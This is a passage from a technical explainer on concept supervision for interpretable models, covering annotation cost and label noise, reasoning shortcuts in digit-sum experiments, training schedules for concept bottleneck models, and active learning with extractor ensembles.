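| 32 concepts | 56.8% | 46.2 seconds | 63.6% |
| Example images | – | 11.6 seconds | 60.0% |

People with longer lists missed more concepts and spent less time on each one. The longer lists did not make their guesses about the model worse, but those guesses were barely better than those of people who saw only examples. In a second task, participants chose between simpler explanations and longer ones that matched the model more often. Offered five sizes, 82% of participants preferred 8, 16 or 32 concepts, and 6% preferred 64.

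The researchers suggest an upper limit of 32 concepts. The evidence for that exact number is mostly about preference, since nobody had to work with a longer list. The participants were also members of the public with little knowledge of machine learning, and a radiologist may cope better with terms they use every day. A model that needs more concepts can still be usable if the screen shows only those that affected the decision. But the drop in recognition also matters for annotation, because someone who judges 32 concepts in one sitting will probably miss more of them than someone who judges eight.

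### One label per image or one per class

The cheapest way to label concepts is to do it once for each class. If crows are black, every photograph of a crow gets the label "black". For CUB, Koh and colleagues similarly gave all images of a species the same concept labels, which they chose by majority vote from the labels people had given to individual images. They also dropped concepts present in too few species, which reduced the list from 312 to 112.

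The vote removes some mistakes, but it also removes real differences between images. Saralajew and colleagues found that the class labels matched the original image labels for only about 82% of image–concept pairs. Keeping only the answers that annotators were most certain about raised this to only 84%. In nearly two thirds of the disagreements, the annotator had marked a concept as present but it was absent from the class label. This can happen when males and females of a species look different and one sex is in the minority. In the remaining cases, the class label included a concept that the annotator had not marked, often because the relevant part of the bird was out of sight.

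Class labels also let a model match every concept label without detecting any of the concepts, because it can identify the species and output that species' list. Saralajew and colleagues trained a model whose concept scores each came from a small patch of the image, so they could see which patch it used. The strongest response for a concept about the bird's body was near the body only 18% of the time with class labels, compared with 46% with image labels. The model trained on class labels often used the head instead.

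Labelling by class can reinforce a reasoning shortcut instead of exposing it. Suppose most of the scenes labelled "stop" contain a red light, and a minority contain a pedestrian. A majority vote within each class would label every "stop" scene "red light, no pedestrian" and every "go" scene "neither". These labels are exactly the outputs of the merging extractor described earlier. Training on them would teach the model the shortcut, and a model that used the shortcut would score perfectly when tested on them. Concepts that vary among inputs with the same task label need to be labelled image by image.

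### Yes-or-no labels and graded ones

Annotators are often unsure, and a yes-or-no label doesn't record this. CUB's annotators could say whether they were guessing, probably right or definitely right, but Collins, Raman and colleagues (2023) found in *Human Uncertainty in Concept-Based AI Systems* that these words are hard to convert into probabilities. Someone who is "probably" right about a beak's shape might be 60% or 90% sure, and might be hesitating between two shapes or among all of them. When the researchers used these answers as interventions, the number they chose for "probably" sometimes changed the model's accuracy greatly.

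They therefore collected a new set of labels, CUB-S, in which people gave percentages. Each of 89 crowd workers labelled two bird photographs on all 28 groups of concepts, choosing the plausible options and dragging a bar to show how likely each was. For a beak, a worker might give 70% to "dagger" and 30% to "pointed". This produced 4,984 group labels.

Most annotators gave reasonably accurate percentages, but a few gave very poor ones. On average, people rated unlikely options too low and likely options too high. The most common answers were 0 and 100, and many people left the bar at its default of 50. The researchers judged accuracy against the average labels for each species, which are imperfect, so some apparent errors may be correct descriptions of unusual photographs. Existing models had difficulty using the new labels as interventions, and some of the uncertain answers turned a correct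 prediction into a wrong one.

Percentages also take annotators substantially longer. A faster option is to add "cannot tell" to yes and no, and to record it as a separate value. Collins and colleagues tested this on CheXpert, a collection of chest X-rays in which about 5% of the concept labels are "uncertain". Interventions worked less well when the researchers treated "uncertain" as "absent" than when they gave it its own value. In a safety application, recording a hidden pedestrian as "absent" would also train the model on a false label.

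### Crowd workers, specialists and second opinions

Crowd workers can label pedestrians or wing colours, but few could recognise telangiectasia, the small visible blood vessels that often appear on skin cancers. For SkinCon, one dermatologist with six years of experience labelled all the images. Another dermatologist reviewed the concepts already marked on 323 images and agreed with 1,056 of 1,082 (97.6%). Two others labelled 956 images independently, and their labels matched the originals 94% of the time.

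Both figures are weaker evidence than they look. The dermatologist who reviewed existing marks could reject wrong ones, but the procedure did not count concepts that the first labeller had missed. For the independent labels, the 1,082 marks on 323 images average only three or four of the 48 concepts per image. If the 94% covers all 48, someone who marked nothing would have agreed about 93% of the time. It would be more informative to report, for each concept, how often both people marked it among the images where at least one did.

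Several annotators can correct one another's mistakes. If each is wrong 10% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority vote of three is wrong only 2.8% of the time. Patterson and Hays used three workers per label and counted a concept as present if at least two said so. They also required workers to pass a quiz by finding 90% of the concepts present, and removed those whose work was poor. Voting doesn't help when annotators all make the same mistake, such as missing a cyclist in a dark photograph. If they disagree because the definition is unclear, it is better to rewrite the definition than to settle the disagreement by vote.

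### What wrong labels do to a model

To measure how much wrong labels reduce accuracy, Park, Mun and colleagues (2025), in *An Analysis of Concept Bottleneck Models*, flipped each concept label in CUB with a fixed probability and trained a concept bottleneck model on the result. With clean labels, the model identified 74.3% of the birds correctly. Flipping 10% of the labels lowered accuracy by 16.6 percentage points, and flipping 40% lowered it to 4.0%. Corrupting the species labels as well made little further difference. Accuracy was more robust on a second dataset, which covers 50 kinds of animal, where it fell by 9.4 points at a noise level of 30%.

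Average concept accuracy was a poor measure of the harm done by wrong labels. When 40% of the labels were wrong, it fell only from 96.5% to 85.4%, but most of that drop came from about 23% of the concepts. Those concepts were 39.6% accurate, while the others were 98.6% accurate. For 189 of the 200 species, the five concepts with the most influence on the prediction were all in the less accurate group.

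Labels for rare concepts are especially vulnerable to annotator error. Suppose a concept is present in 5% of images and annotators get 10% of labels wrong. They correctly mark it as present in 4.5% of all images and wrongly mark it as present in 9.5%, so only about a third of the "present" labels are correct. The majority vote of three described above raises that share to about 65%.

Correcting the concepts after training did not fully repair the models. When the researchers replaced every predicted concept with its true value, the model trained on clean labels was right 99.8% of the time, but the one trained with 40% noise reached only 53.1%. Its inference layer had learned the wrong relationship between concepts and species. Real annotators don't make mistakes at random, so we can't use these figures to predict the effect of a particular labelling error. Random errors tend to cancel out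 over many images, but if annotators consistently label people in wheelchairs as "no pedestrian", the model will learn to do the same.

### What real datasets required

Sinha and Zhang (2025) say in *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* that the cost of human labelling limits how far supervised concept models can scale. Yet dataset papers seldom report that cost. The table includes Derm7pt, a set of skin images labelled with criteria for melanoma.

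| Dataset | Concepts | Images | Annotators | Published time or cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB-200-2011 | 312, in 28 groups | 11,788 | One crowd worker per image | No total |
| SkinCon | 48 | 3,886 | One dermatologist, with checks by others | None |
| Derm7pt | 7 | 1,011 | Not stated by Daneshjou and colleagues | Not stated by Daneshjou and colleagues |
| CUB-S | 28 groups, with percentages | Two per annotator | 89 crowd workers | $9 an hour, or up to $10 with a bonus; no total |
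| COCO Attributes, fully labelled part | 196 | 20,112 objects | Three crowd workers per label | About $7,240 |

Wah and colleagues do not report the pay or the total time for CUB's concept labels. The released data include the seconds spent on each answer, according to the README file of *The Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 Dataset*, so someone could add up the time but not the pay. Daneshjou and colleagues do not report how long the dermatologists spent or what their time cost.

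SkinCon's labeller also spent time on 460 images that turned out to be unusable, about one in eight of those examined. The researchers drew the larger part of the collection at random, so rare concepts remained rare. In their own tests, training a reliable detector took about 50 images of a concept, and only 22 of the 48 concepts appeared that often in the randomly drawn part. Some, including "burrow" and "gray", appeared in only five images.

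COCO Attributes is the only one of these with a published labelling cost, but that cost is a poor guide to a budget today. Workers received 10 cents per task, which averaged 196 judgements, and Amazon received a 2-cent fee. At five seconds per judgement, workers would have earned about 37 cents an hour. They were probably much faster, since they only had to tick the concepts that applied, but the low total still reflects very low pay.

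### A worked bill

Suppose a team wants to label 10,000 images with 20 concepts, using three annotators who take five seconds per judgement:

10,000 × 20 × 3 × 5 seconds = 3,000,000 seconds, or about 833 hours.

At the $12 an hour that Ramaswamy and colleagues paid, this comes to $10,000. Specialists at an assumed $150 an hour would cost $125,000. These figures leave out the cost of finding images, training annotators, settling disagreements and redoing bad work.

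Five seconds is a guess, and the real time depends on the concept. Participants in the study by Ramaswamy and colleagues took 1.4 to 2.2 seconds per concept, including the time to guess the model's prediction. At 1.7 seconds, the same job would take about 283 hours. But people working at roughly that speed, with 16 concepts, missed 39% of the concepts that were present. A team should time a few hundred images and check the answers before setting a budget.

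The labelling cost grows in proportion to the number of concepts, but the number of possible combinations doubles with each added concept. Twenty yes-or-no concepts allow 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 combinations, so the 10,000 images would cover less than 1% of them even if each image showed a different one. Labelling one image of each combination would take about 87,000 hours, or 42 years of full-time work for one person, and cost just over $1 million at $12 an hour.

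Some combinations are impossible, and others are so rare that nobody has a picture of them. Without another way to search, annotators would have to look through 100,000 scenes on average to find a combination that occurs once in 100,000. The team would also need several varied images of each combination. Machine-made labels can lower the price of each judgement, but they cannot supply missing images.

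### Which concepts to label first

Since a team cannot label everything, it should first label the concepts whose confusion would cause harm. Marconato and colleagues describe reducing reasoning shortcuts without a large annotation cost as an open problem, so for now most teams will have to leave some concepts uncertain.

For each pair of concepts that the rules allow a model to confuse, the team can ask what would happen in every planned use if the model confused them. For the car in the earlier examples, the team would label "pedestrian" first because an ambulance may reuse the concepts. Labelling it in all 10,000 images would take about 42 hours and cost $500 at the same rates. Under the stop rule, any remaining shortcuts would then affect only red lights.

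This order can differ sharply from one based on convenience, which favors common concepts because they are the easiest to collect. Koh and colleagues dropped rare concepts from CUB, which is reasonable when the aim is to compare models on bird species. In a car or a clinic, however, a rare concept may matter most. The money saved by spending less on harmless confusions can pay for finding images of pedestrians at night, partly hidden pedestrians and people in wheelchairs, and for having several annotators label each image. Telling a red light from a stop sign can wait, as long as every planned use requires the car to stop for both.

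## Training with concept labels

Concept supervision adds a penalty for wrong concepts to the usual penalty for wrong task labels. Koh and colleagues write the combined loss for a concept bottleneck model as

total loss = Σᵢ [ L_Y(f(g(xᵢ)), yᵢ) + λ Σⱼ L_C(gⱼ(xᵢ), cᵢⱼ) ]

- xᵢ is a training image, yᵢ is its task label, and cᵢⱼ is its label for concept j.
- g is the concept extractor and f is the inference layer.
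- L_Y and L_C measure how wrong the task label and each concept are, for example with log loss.
- λ is a number the developers choose, which sets how much a wrong concept counts.

If people have labelled only some images or concepts, the second sum covers only those. In a neuro-symbolic predictor, the rules determine f, so training changes only the extractor.

In a scene with a pedestrian and no red light, an accurate extractor might give "pedestrian" a probability of 0.9 and "red light" 0.2, while a faulty one gives the reverse. As in the earlier example, both give "stop" a probability of 0.92, so both have a task loss of −ln 0.92 = 0.08. However, the accurate extractor's concept loss is −ln 0.9 − ln 0.8 = 0.33, while the faulty one's is −ln 0.2 − ln 0.1 = 3.91. If λ is zero, the concept loss is ignored and training does not favour either extractor. Raising λ to 0.1 makes the total losses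 0.12 and 0.47, so training moves the extractor towards the right concepts.

### Three training schedules

Koh and colleagues compared three ways of using this loss.

In independent training, the extractor learns from images and concept labels, and the inference layer learns separately from the true concept labels and the task labels. The inference layer receives the extractor's predicted concepts only when the model is in use, and these predictions contain errors that were absent from the layer's training data.

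In sequential training, the developers first train the extractor in the same way, then freeze it and train the inference layer on its predictions. If the extractor is bad at recognising beak shapes, the inference layer can learn to give them less weight.

In joint training, both parts learn at once from the combined loss. The extractor can adjust its concepts to help predict the task label, which often raises task accuracy but also allows leakage, where the concept values carry extra information about that label.

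As λ approaches zero, the joint model becomes a standard network that ignores the concept labels. If λ instead grows without limit, fitting those labels takes complete priority and the result approaches sequential training.

*Uncertainty-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models with Enhanced Interpretability* (2025) describes independent training as best at preserving the human meaning of the concepts, though it tends to perform worse, and sequential training as a compromise. Both use the same extractor, so they differ only in the inference layer. Independent training fits this layer to the human concept labels, while sequential training fits it to the extractor's outputs, which may include "pedestrian" when no pedestrian is present. A sequentially trained layer can therefore compensate for a faulty concept, and good task accuracy may hide the fault from an approver.

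### Choosing the weight

No single value of λ suits every model, because its effect depends on the number of concepts and on how the developers measure the two losses. Koh and colleagues tried several values and kept the model with the best task accuracy among those whose concept accuracy stayed high on validation images. This gave λ = 0.01 for birds and λ = 1 for knee X-rays. The bird model has 112 concepts, so their combined weight is about 1.1, slightly more than that of the task label.

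If the weight λ is too low, the model can be accurate but have unusable concepts. When Koh and colleagues lowered λ to 0.01 on the knee X-rays, giving the model the true concepts made its grades slightly less accurate.

Their selection rule suits a comparison of task accuracy. For a model that someone has to approve, it makes more sense to set a minimum accuracy for each concept that matters, discard every value of λ that misses any of these minimums, and only then compare task accuracy. A single λ also gives every concept the same weight. A team worried about pedestrians could give that concept a larger weight, so that hundreds of easy "clear road" labels do not outweigh the few scenes with a person in them.

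### Changing the background behind the birds

In 2020, Koh and colleagues ran the best-known test of whether concept supervision prevents shortcuts. They first trained models to tell apart 200 bird species in ordinary CUB photographs. They then built a second dataset, TravelingBirds, by cutting each bird out of its photograph and pasting it onto a new background. In the training images, each species had its own kind of background, so all robins might appear against the sky. For the test images, they shuffled which background went with which species, so the robins might all be on grass.

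| Model | Species error, ordinary photographs | Concept error, ordinary photographs | Species error, changed backgrounds | Concept error, changed backgrounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard network | 17.5% | – | 62.7% | – |
| Joint | 19.9% | 3.1% | 48.2% | 6.9% |
| Sequential | 24.3% | 3.4% | 49.6% | 7.2% |
| Independent | 24.0% | 3.4% | 48.2% | 7.2% |

On ordinary photographs, the bottleneck reduced accuracy somewhat. The joint model came closest to the standard network, partly because its inference layer received the extractor's raw scores. When that layer received probabilities between 0 and 1 instead, the joint model's error rose to 22.4%. The lowest error, 16.2%, came from a network that learned the concepts as a side task and did not have to use them for its answer. Concept labels can therefore improve a model without making its answers depend on the concepts, but an inspector then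 has no assurance that the model's stated concepts had anything to do with its answer.

When the backgrounds were changed, the order reversed, and the joint and independent models made about 23% fewer errors than the standard network. Koh and colleagues attribute this to different species sharing the same concepts. In the training images, each species always appeared in one kind of place, but black wings appeared in many places because many species have them. The background was therefore a much better clue to the species than to any one concept.

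The bottleneck models still misidentified nearly half the birds. They also got about eight concepts wrong per bird, up from about four. Because all birds of a species shared the same concept labels in training, the models could still infer the species from the place and output that species' labels. Koh and colleagues call this a toy experiment and do not expect an arbitrary set of concepts to make a model more robust. The benefit depends on the concepts being less correlated with the misleading feature than the task label is. If pneumonia and every sign of pneumonia are more common at one hospital, training on the signs offers little protection.

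Koh and colleagues also analysed a simple case in which the concepts and the target are both linear functions of the input plus random noise. They compared an independently trained bottleneck with a standard model by their excess error, meaning the error above the lowest achievable. With a very large training set, the ratio of the two is at most

(k/d × σ_Y² + σ_C²) / (σ_Y² + σ_C²)

where k is the number of concepts, d is the number of input values, and σ_Y² and σ_C² are the amounts of noise in the target and the concepts. With 10 concepts, 1,000 inputs, σ_Y² = 1 and σ_C² = 0.1, the bottleneck has at most a tenth of the standard model's excess error. If the concepts are as noisy as the target, the bound is about half. Real networks are not linear, but the formula gives one reason to prefer a few clean concepts to many doubtful ones.

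### Concept lists that are too short, or contain the shortcut

Later work has tested concept lists that are not as good as the one for birds. Espinosa Zarlenga, Dominici and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning*, kept a random 25% of the CUB concepts. An ordinary bottleneck model then identified 56.5% of the birds in unaltered photographs, compared with 71.4% for a standard network. Many newer designs solve this problem by adding a side channel that carries other information from the image to the inference layer. One such design, the concept embedding model, identified 74.4% with the same 25% of concepts.

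The side channel brings back some of the risk that the bottleneck removed, since it can also carry information about the background. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues found that the side channel could do harm when test images differed from the training images. Misleading information still reached the inference layer after someone corrected every concept, whereas in an ordinary bottleneck those corrections removed it.

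Their own design, MixCEM, closes the side channel when a concept prediction is uncertain. It represents each concept by a fixed list of numbers and adds further numbers computed from the image, scaled by 1 − H(p). H(p) is the entropy of the concept's predicted probability p, which is 1 at p = 0.5 and falls towards 0 as p approaches 0 or 1. The image-based numbers therefore disappear at p = 0.5 and keep about 92% of their size at p = 0.99.

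On a version of TravelingBirds with a short concept list, MixCEM did better than the other models tested. Once people had corrected all the concepts, it beat its closest competitor by more than 10 percentage points on the changed backgrounds. With the full list and no corrections, the older ProbCBM did better. Both models keep each concept's representation fixed across images, and Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues think this is why the background affects them less. But a gate based on uncertainty could fail if a familiar background made the model confident, because the side channel would stay open.

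A concept list can also contain the shortcut itself. Most training images in the Waterbirds dataset show its two classes, waterbirds and landbirds, in their usual habitats. *Hoeffding Concept Bottleneck Models with Applications to Overhead Images* (2026) examined two bottleneck models on this dataset whose concepts described both the bird and the background, and found that both models relied on the background concepts. Retraining them with only the bird concepts raised their scores on the hardest groups of images by 0.064 to 0.133, while retraining with only the background concepts lowered those scores by 0.075 to 0.117. Deleting the background concepts from a finished model without retraining it could make the scores for waterbirds collapse.

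One advantage of the bottleneck here was that the background was named in the list, so the researchers could find it and remove it.

### Two labelled digits

The bird experiments concern irrelevant features of the image. To see what concept labels do about reasoning shortcuts, Marconato and colleagues used arithmetic, where the correct concepts are certain. Their models saw pictures of two handwritten digits and learned from the sum. One network read each digit separately, and the addition rule was fixed. The training data contained only these sums, with the digits in either order:

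- 0 + 6 = 6, 2 + 8 = 10, 4 + 6 = 10 and 4 + 8 = 12
- 1 + 5 = 6, 3 + 7 = 10, 1 + 9 = 10 and 3 + 9 = 12

These do not determine how the network reads each digit. Suppose it reads a 6 as some number a. To get the even sums right, it must read 0 as 6 − a, 4 as 10 − a, 8 as a + 2, and 2 as 8 − a. All of these are single digits only if a is between 1 and 6, which gives six readings. The odd digits also have six, so 36 combined readings fit, and only one is correct. (Marconato and colleagues give 49, but solving the equations leaves six for each set of digits.) One of the wrong readings gets every sum right while misreading every digit. It uses only three names, reading 0, 1, 5 and 6 as 3; 2, 3, 7 and 8 as 5; and 4 and 9 as 7.

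The researchers supplied concept labels only for 4 and 9, which should be enough. If the network has to read 4 correctly, then a must be 6, and all the even digits follow. Reading 9 correctly determines the odd digits in the same way.

They tested three neuro-symbolic methods. DeepProbLog computes the probability of each sum from the digit probabilities, as in the probabilistic predictor described earlier. Semantic Loss and Logic Tensor Networks both use the rule as a penalty during training. Semantic Loss also uses a small additional network to predict the sum. Some runs included an entropy penalty, which pushes the model to use all ten digit names about equally often, or a reconstruction penalty. The table gives average F1 scores over 10 runs, where 100 is perfect.

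| Added to training on sums | DeepProbLog: sums / digits | Semantic Loss: sums / digits | Logic Tensor Networks: sums / digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 85.1 / 0.1 | 99.3 / 0.2 | 98.1 / 0.3 |
| Labels for 4 and 9 | 84.9 / 0.1 | 99.3 / 21.5 | 98.1 / 0.2 |
| Entropy penalty only | 98.1 / 0.1 | 99.4 / 0.1 | 81.9 / 53.9 |
| Labels and reconstruction | 84.0 / 1.9 | 99.3 / 61.5 | 98.1 / 0.2 |
| Labels and entropy penalty | 91.9 / 88.0 | 99.4 / 41.5 | 98.2 / 98.6 |
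| All three | 95.4 / 96.2 | 99.5 / 47.2 | 98.1 / 98.5 |

Without concept labels, two of the methods predicted sums almost perfectly but identified no digits correctly. Adding only the labels changed very little, although in theory the labels ruled out every wrong way of reading the digits.

The theory assumes that training fits the sums and the concept labels perfectly, but in these experiments it did not. DeepProbLog got stuck in a poor solution that misread even the 4s and 9s it had labels for. For Logic Tensor Networks, the researchers had to reduce the weight on the concept loss to 0.01 because a larger weight interfered with learning the sums. They chose settings first by the score on the sums, as a developer naturally would, but this is a bad way to choose if the concepts matter. Semantic Loss did learn to read 4 and 9, but its additional network could produce the right sum from wrong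 digits, so reading 4 correctly did not force the model to read the other digits correctly.

The entropy penalty helped the first and third methods because it discourages readings that use only a few names. It could not have been enough alone, because one of the 36 readings swaps even and odd digits, with 0 read as 5 and 1 read as 6, and still uses all ten names. Concept labels rule out that reading, and the entropy penalty makes it easier for training to move away from the readings that use three names. A count of shortcuts therefore gives the smallest set of labels that could work, and a team should plan to collect more.

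Adding a second task worked better than any of these. In another experiment, the models were trained only on the digit pairs 0 and 1, 0 and 2, and 1 and 3. All three methods had digit scores of about zero when the models learned to predict only the sum. When the models also had to predict the product, the scores were 99.8, 99.8 and 98.3, without any concept labels.

### Learning the rules as well

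In these experiments the researchers supplied the rule of addition. A concept bottleneck model has to learn its inference layer, which allows more wrong solutions because errors in the concepts and the rule can cancel out. Bortolotti and colleagues extended the count of shortcuts to cover these joint reasoning shortcuts by counting pairs of extractors and inference layers, rather than extractors that fit a fixed rule.

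Suppose the only digits are 0, 1 and 2, the training data contain all nine ordered pairs, and the task label is whether the sum is odd. If the rule is fixed, six ways of reading the digits fit the labels, and five of them are wrong. For example, the network may read 2 as 0, since both are even.

If the model learns the rule, the inference layer is a table with nine entries, one for each pair of predicted digits. The extractor then only has to avoid giving an even digit and an odd digit the same name, and 12 readings do this. Six of them give each digit a different name, and each works with exactly one table. Bortolotti and colleagues count these six pairs of reading and table as correct, because names are arbitrary without concept labels and a table can undo a renaming. The other six readings give 0 and 2 the same name. They use only two names, so only four of the nine entries matter, and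 each of the other five can hold either value. That gives 6 × 2⁵ = 192 wrong pairs, compared with five wrong readings under the fixed rule.

The gap is much wider with eight digits, where Bortolotti and colleagues count more than 10⁵ shortcuts for a fixed rule and more than 10²⁰ for a learned one. Most of the extra shortcuts differ only in table entries that the model never uses. Without those, the count for the learned rule falls to a few million, and in the small case it falls from 192 to six. A learned rule still adds real shortcuts, but far fewer than the full totals.

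In experiments, the harm from leaving out concept labels depended on the task. A bottleneck model that learned ordinary sums from every pair of digits, a task with no joint shortcuts, scored 98 on the sums and 99 on the digits, and its learned rule scored 100 when given the true digits. When the task label was only whether the sum was odd, the same kind of model scored 90 on the labels, 9 on the digits and 54 on the rule, about what guessing would achieve. A neuro-symbolic predictor that received the correct rule scored 99 on the labels but 43 on the digits, so knowing the rule helped but did not make up for the missing concept labels.

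### Accurate concepts and a wrong rule

Complete concept labels solve the problem of shortcuts in the extractor, but the inference layer can still be wrong because it learns only from the combinations of concepts that occur in the training data.

Suppose pedestrians appear in the training scenes only when the light is red. An inference layer that ignores pedestrians and stops for red lights gets every training scene right. Even if the extractor recognises pedestrians perfectly, the car will still drive on when someone steps out at a green light. Bortolotti and colleagues note that a learned inference layer can use either of two strongly correlated concepts in place of the other. In their overview, Marconato and colleagues likewise warn that high concept accuracy does not mean the model has recovered the right rule.

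Bortolotti and colleagues tested this with their earlier odd-or-even task, whose training pairs never put an even digit before an odd one. They evaluated the models on the missing pairs. Some models received concept labels for all the digits and learned only the concepts at first, then trained on both losses together. Some received rule examples, in which the inference layer gets the true digits and learns the correct task label. All scores are again out of 100.

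| Added to training | Task labels, familiar pairs | Task labels, new pairs | Learned rule given true digits, new pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 99 | 1 | 47 |
| Rule examples | 99 | 1 | 58 |
| Concept labels | 97 | 40 | 31 |
| Both | 97 | 97 | 69 |

The models with no additional supervision were nearly perfect on familiar pairs and almost always wrong on new ones. Concept labels raised the score on new pairs to only 40. Misread digits don't fully explain this low score, because the learned rule scored only 31 even when given the true digits (last column). With both kinds of supervision, the models predicted the task labels correctly on new pairs, but the score for the rule varied greatly between runs. On the unbiased version of the task, reconstruction and entropy penalties did not improve the concepts or the rule beyond what concept labels had already achieved.

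Where the correct rule is known, as it is for the highway code, the simplest remedy is to write it down instead of learning it. A medical team may have no agreed rule to write, but it can still list the combinations of concepts that never occur in its training data and ask an expert for the correct answer to each important one. Bortolotti and colleagues note that concept labels already provide examples of the rule, and that developers can also collect such examples separately. This makes gaps in the rule much easier to fill than gaps in the extractor's training. For example, the extractor needs photographs to learn to recognise a pedestrian at a green light, but developers can teach the inference layer to stop in that case with a single line that pairs "pedestrian, no red light" with "stop".

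### Labelling the steps of a language model

When a language model writes out its reasoning, the final answer corresponds to the task label and the written steps correspond roughly to the concepts. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) compared training on final answers with training on steps, using school maths problems and a model with 70 billion parameters.

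In the version based on final answers, the model started from five worked examples, wrote many solutions to each training problem, and trained on those that reached the right answer. In the version based on steps, it trained on solutions that people had written out in full. For each test problem, the model produced 96 solutions, and the researchers chose one either by taking the most common answer or by using a second model to score them.

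Some scoring models were trained on final answers alone, and others on human step labels. Annotators read 1,560 model-written solutions and marked the first serious mistake in each, which produced 9,856 step labels. Among solutions with a correct final answer, the reasoning error in the table is the share that contained at least one wrong step.

| Main model trained on | How the researchers chose a solution | Final-answer error | Reasoning error |
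|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers | Most common answer | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Human-written steps | Most common answer | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Final answers | Scorer trained on final answers | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Human-written steps | Scorer trained on final answers | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Human-written steps | Scorer trained on human step labels | 14.1% | 3.5% |

Training on steps hardly changed the number of correct answers, but it reduced the number reached through bad reasoning. In one example, a model trained on final answers wrote that "there are 2 days in a day" and still reached the correct total. The reasoning error rates are imprecise because two annotators often disagreed about the same solution. The rates for the first two rows are 7.9% and 4.8% when counting only mistakes that both annotators marked, and 31.7% and 18.0% when counting mistakes that either marked.

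Step labels made less difference to the scoring model than one might expect. A scorer trained only on final answers agreed with the human step labels 85% of the time, but just 77% of the time with the final-answer labels it was trained on. Uesato and colleagues suggest that recognising a sound step is easier than working out the answer. They also point out that in maths a wrong step seldom leads to a right answer, so final answers contain a lot of information about the steps. They expect a wider gap between training on steps and training on final answers outside mathematics. With the stop rule, by contrast, mistaking a pedestrian for a red light leads to the right answer every time.

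The comparison with concepts is limited because, as Uesato and colleagues caution, the steps a language model writes do not necessarily represent the computation that produced its answer. Training the model to write correct steps may therefore leave that computation unchanged. In a concept bottleneck without a side channel, by contrast, the inference layer uses only the predicted concepts.

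## Reducing the number of human labels

In the earlier example, labelling 20 concepts in 10,000 images took 833 hours. A team can reduce this time by choosing more carefully which images people label, using each label more efficiently, or having another model write the labels. It can also change the training so that the task labels alone rule out more wrong concepts.

### Labelling where extractors disagree

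In each round of active learning, a program picks the images the current model is least certain about, people label them, and training continues with the new labels. This only helps if the model is uncertain about the concepts it gets wrong, but neuro-symbolic predictors usually aren't.

One reason is that most extractors give each concept its own probability and treat the concepts as independent. Suppose a scene contains a pedestrian and no red light. The label "stop" does not show which hazard is present, so a suitably uncertain extractor might give "pedestrian only" and "red light only" a probability of one half each. An extractor that treats the concepts as independent cannot express this. If it gives each hazard a probability of 0.5, the chance that neither is present is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and the probability of "stop" falls to 0.75. That raises the task loss from 0 to −ln 0.75 = 0.29,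 so training pushes the extractor towards certainty about at least one hazard, which may be the wrong one. In their overview, Marconato and colleagues cite a proof by van Krieken and colleagues that the independence assumption prevents suitable uncertainty under most rules.

*BEARS Make Neuro-Symbolic Models Aware of Their Reasoning Shortcuts* (Marconato, Bortolotti and colleagues, 2024) avoids the problem by training several extractors that solve the task in different ways. Suppose one extractor outputs "red light" for either hazard and another outputs "pedestrian" for either. If the scene contains only a pedestrian, averaging their outputs gives each concept a probability of 0.5. The probability of "stop" is still 1, because each extractor separately leads to "stop". The two extractors agree on an empty road. The average is therefore uncertain about exactly those concepts that the task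 labels do not determine.

Their method, bears, trains the extractors one after another. Each new extractor t maximises

log-likelihood of the task labels + γ₁ × KL(p_t ‖ p̄) + γ₂ × H(p_t)

- p_t is the set of probabilities that the new extractor gives to the concepts, and p̄ is the average over all the extractors so far, including the new one.
- KL measures how far p_t is from that average, so this term rewards disagreement.
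- H is the entropy of p_t, so this term rewards uncertainty.
- γ₁ and γ₂ are weights that the developers choose.

The first term keeps the task labels right, so the extractors can only disagree about concepts in ways that the rules allow. Other common methods lack this combination. Some make small random changes to a single trained network, which rarely turns one shortcut into another. Ordinary ensembles train several networks but do not use the rules to make them differ.

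Marconato and colleagues compared these methods on sums of the digits 0 to 4, using training pairs that they say determine only the meaning of 0. Three standard predictors got at least 90% of the sums right but only about 43% of the digits. Their calibration error for digits, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, was about 0.7, where 0 is perfect. Ordinary ensembles lowered it to 0.64–0.69, and bears lowered it to 0.36–0.38. With bears, the DeepProbLog predictor was uncertain about every digit except 0. An error near 0.37 still means considerable overconfidence, so the confidence scores are more useful for deciding what to label next than as probabilities that a concept is right.

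The researchers then used the scores to choose which objects to label. The concepts were the shapes and colours of simple objects, and the task was to decide whether a picture followed the same pattern as two others. The predictor started with labels for 10 red squares and received labels for more objects one at a time. With bears, it passed 90% concept accuracy after 50 more objects were labelled. Accuracy levelled off at around 75% when objects were chosen at random or by an ordinary predictor's own uncertainty. Neither alternative reached 90%, so the experiment does not show what fraction of the labels bears would save. It does show that active learning with poor confidence scores can be no better than choosing objects at random.

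An ensemble offers no guarantee of finding every ambiguity. In theory, it may need as many extractors as there are maps that fit the task labels. That is 27 under the stop rule, but 823,543 once the list includes green lights. The experiments used 5 to 10 extractors, with training time growing in proportion. If all of them happen to make the same mistake, the average is confident and nobody is asked to check it. The team also cannot query a scene that is missing from its collection. (The query bounds of Takemura and colleagues, by contrast, come from the rules and need no trained model.)

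NeSyDM, another method by van Krieken and colleagues, gets similar information from a single model. It starts with every concept blank and fills in the blanks over several steps, taking into account those it has already filled. In the scene with one pedestrian, it might first fill in "no pedestrian" and then, because the car must stop, "red light". On another run it might fill in "no red light" and then "pedestrian". Over many runs it can give each answer half the time without ever predicting that there is neither a pedestrian nor a red light. According to the overview by Marconato and colleagues, NeSyDM equalled or beat bears on calibration and on concept accuracy for unfamiliar data. Developers also don't have to choose the number of extractors.

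### Comparing images with a few labelled examples

The digit experiments in the previous section showed that a few labels can have almost no effect on an ordinary network, even when they are enough in theory. *Right for the Right Reasons* (Andolfi and Giunchiglia, 2025) makes fuller use of each label by changing how the extractor recognises concepts.

Their extractor turns an image into an embedding, a list of numbers that acts as a position in space. For each value of a concept, it averages the embeddings of the labelled examples to get a prototype. The probability of a value v then depends on how close a new image x lies to its prototype:

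p(v | x) = exp(−d_v²) / Σ_u exp(−d_u²)

Here d_v is the distance to the prototype of v, and the sum covers all values of the concept. If the squared distances to the "pedestrian" and "no pedestrian" prototypes are 1 and 3, the probability of a pedestrian is 0.37 / (0.37 + 0.05) = 0.88.

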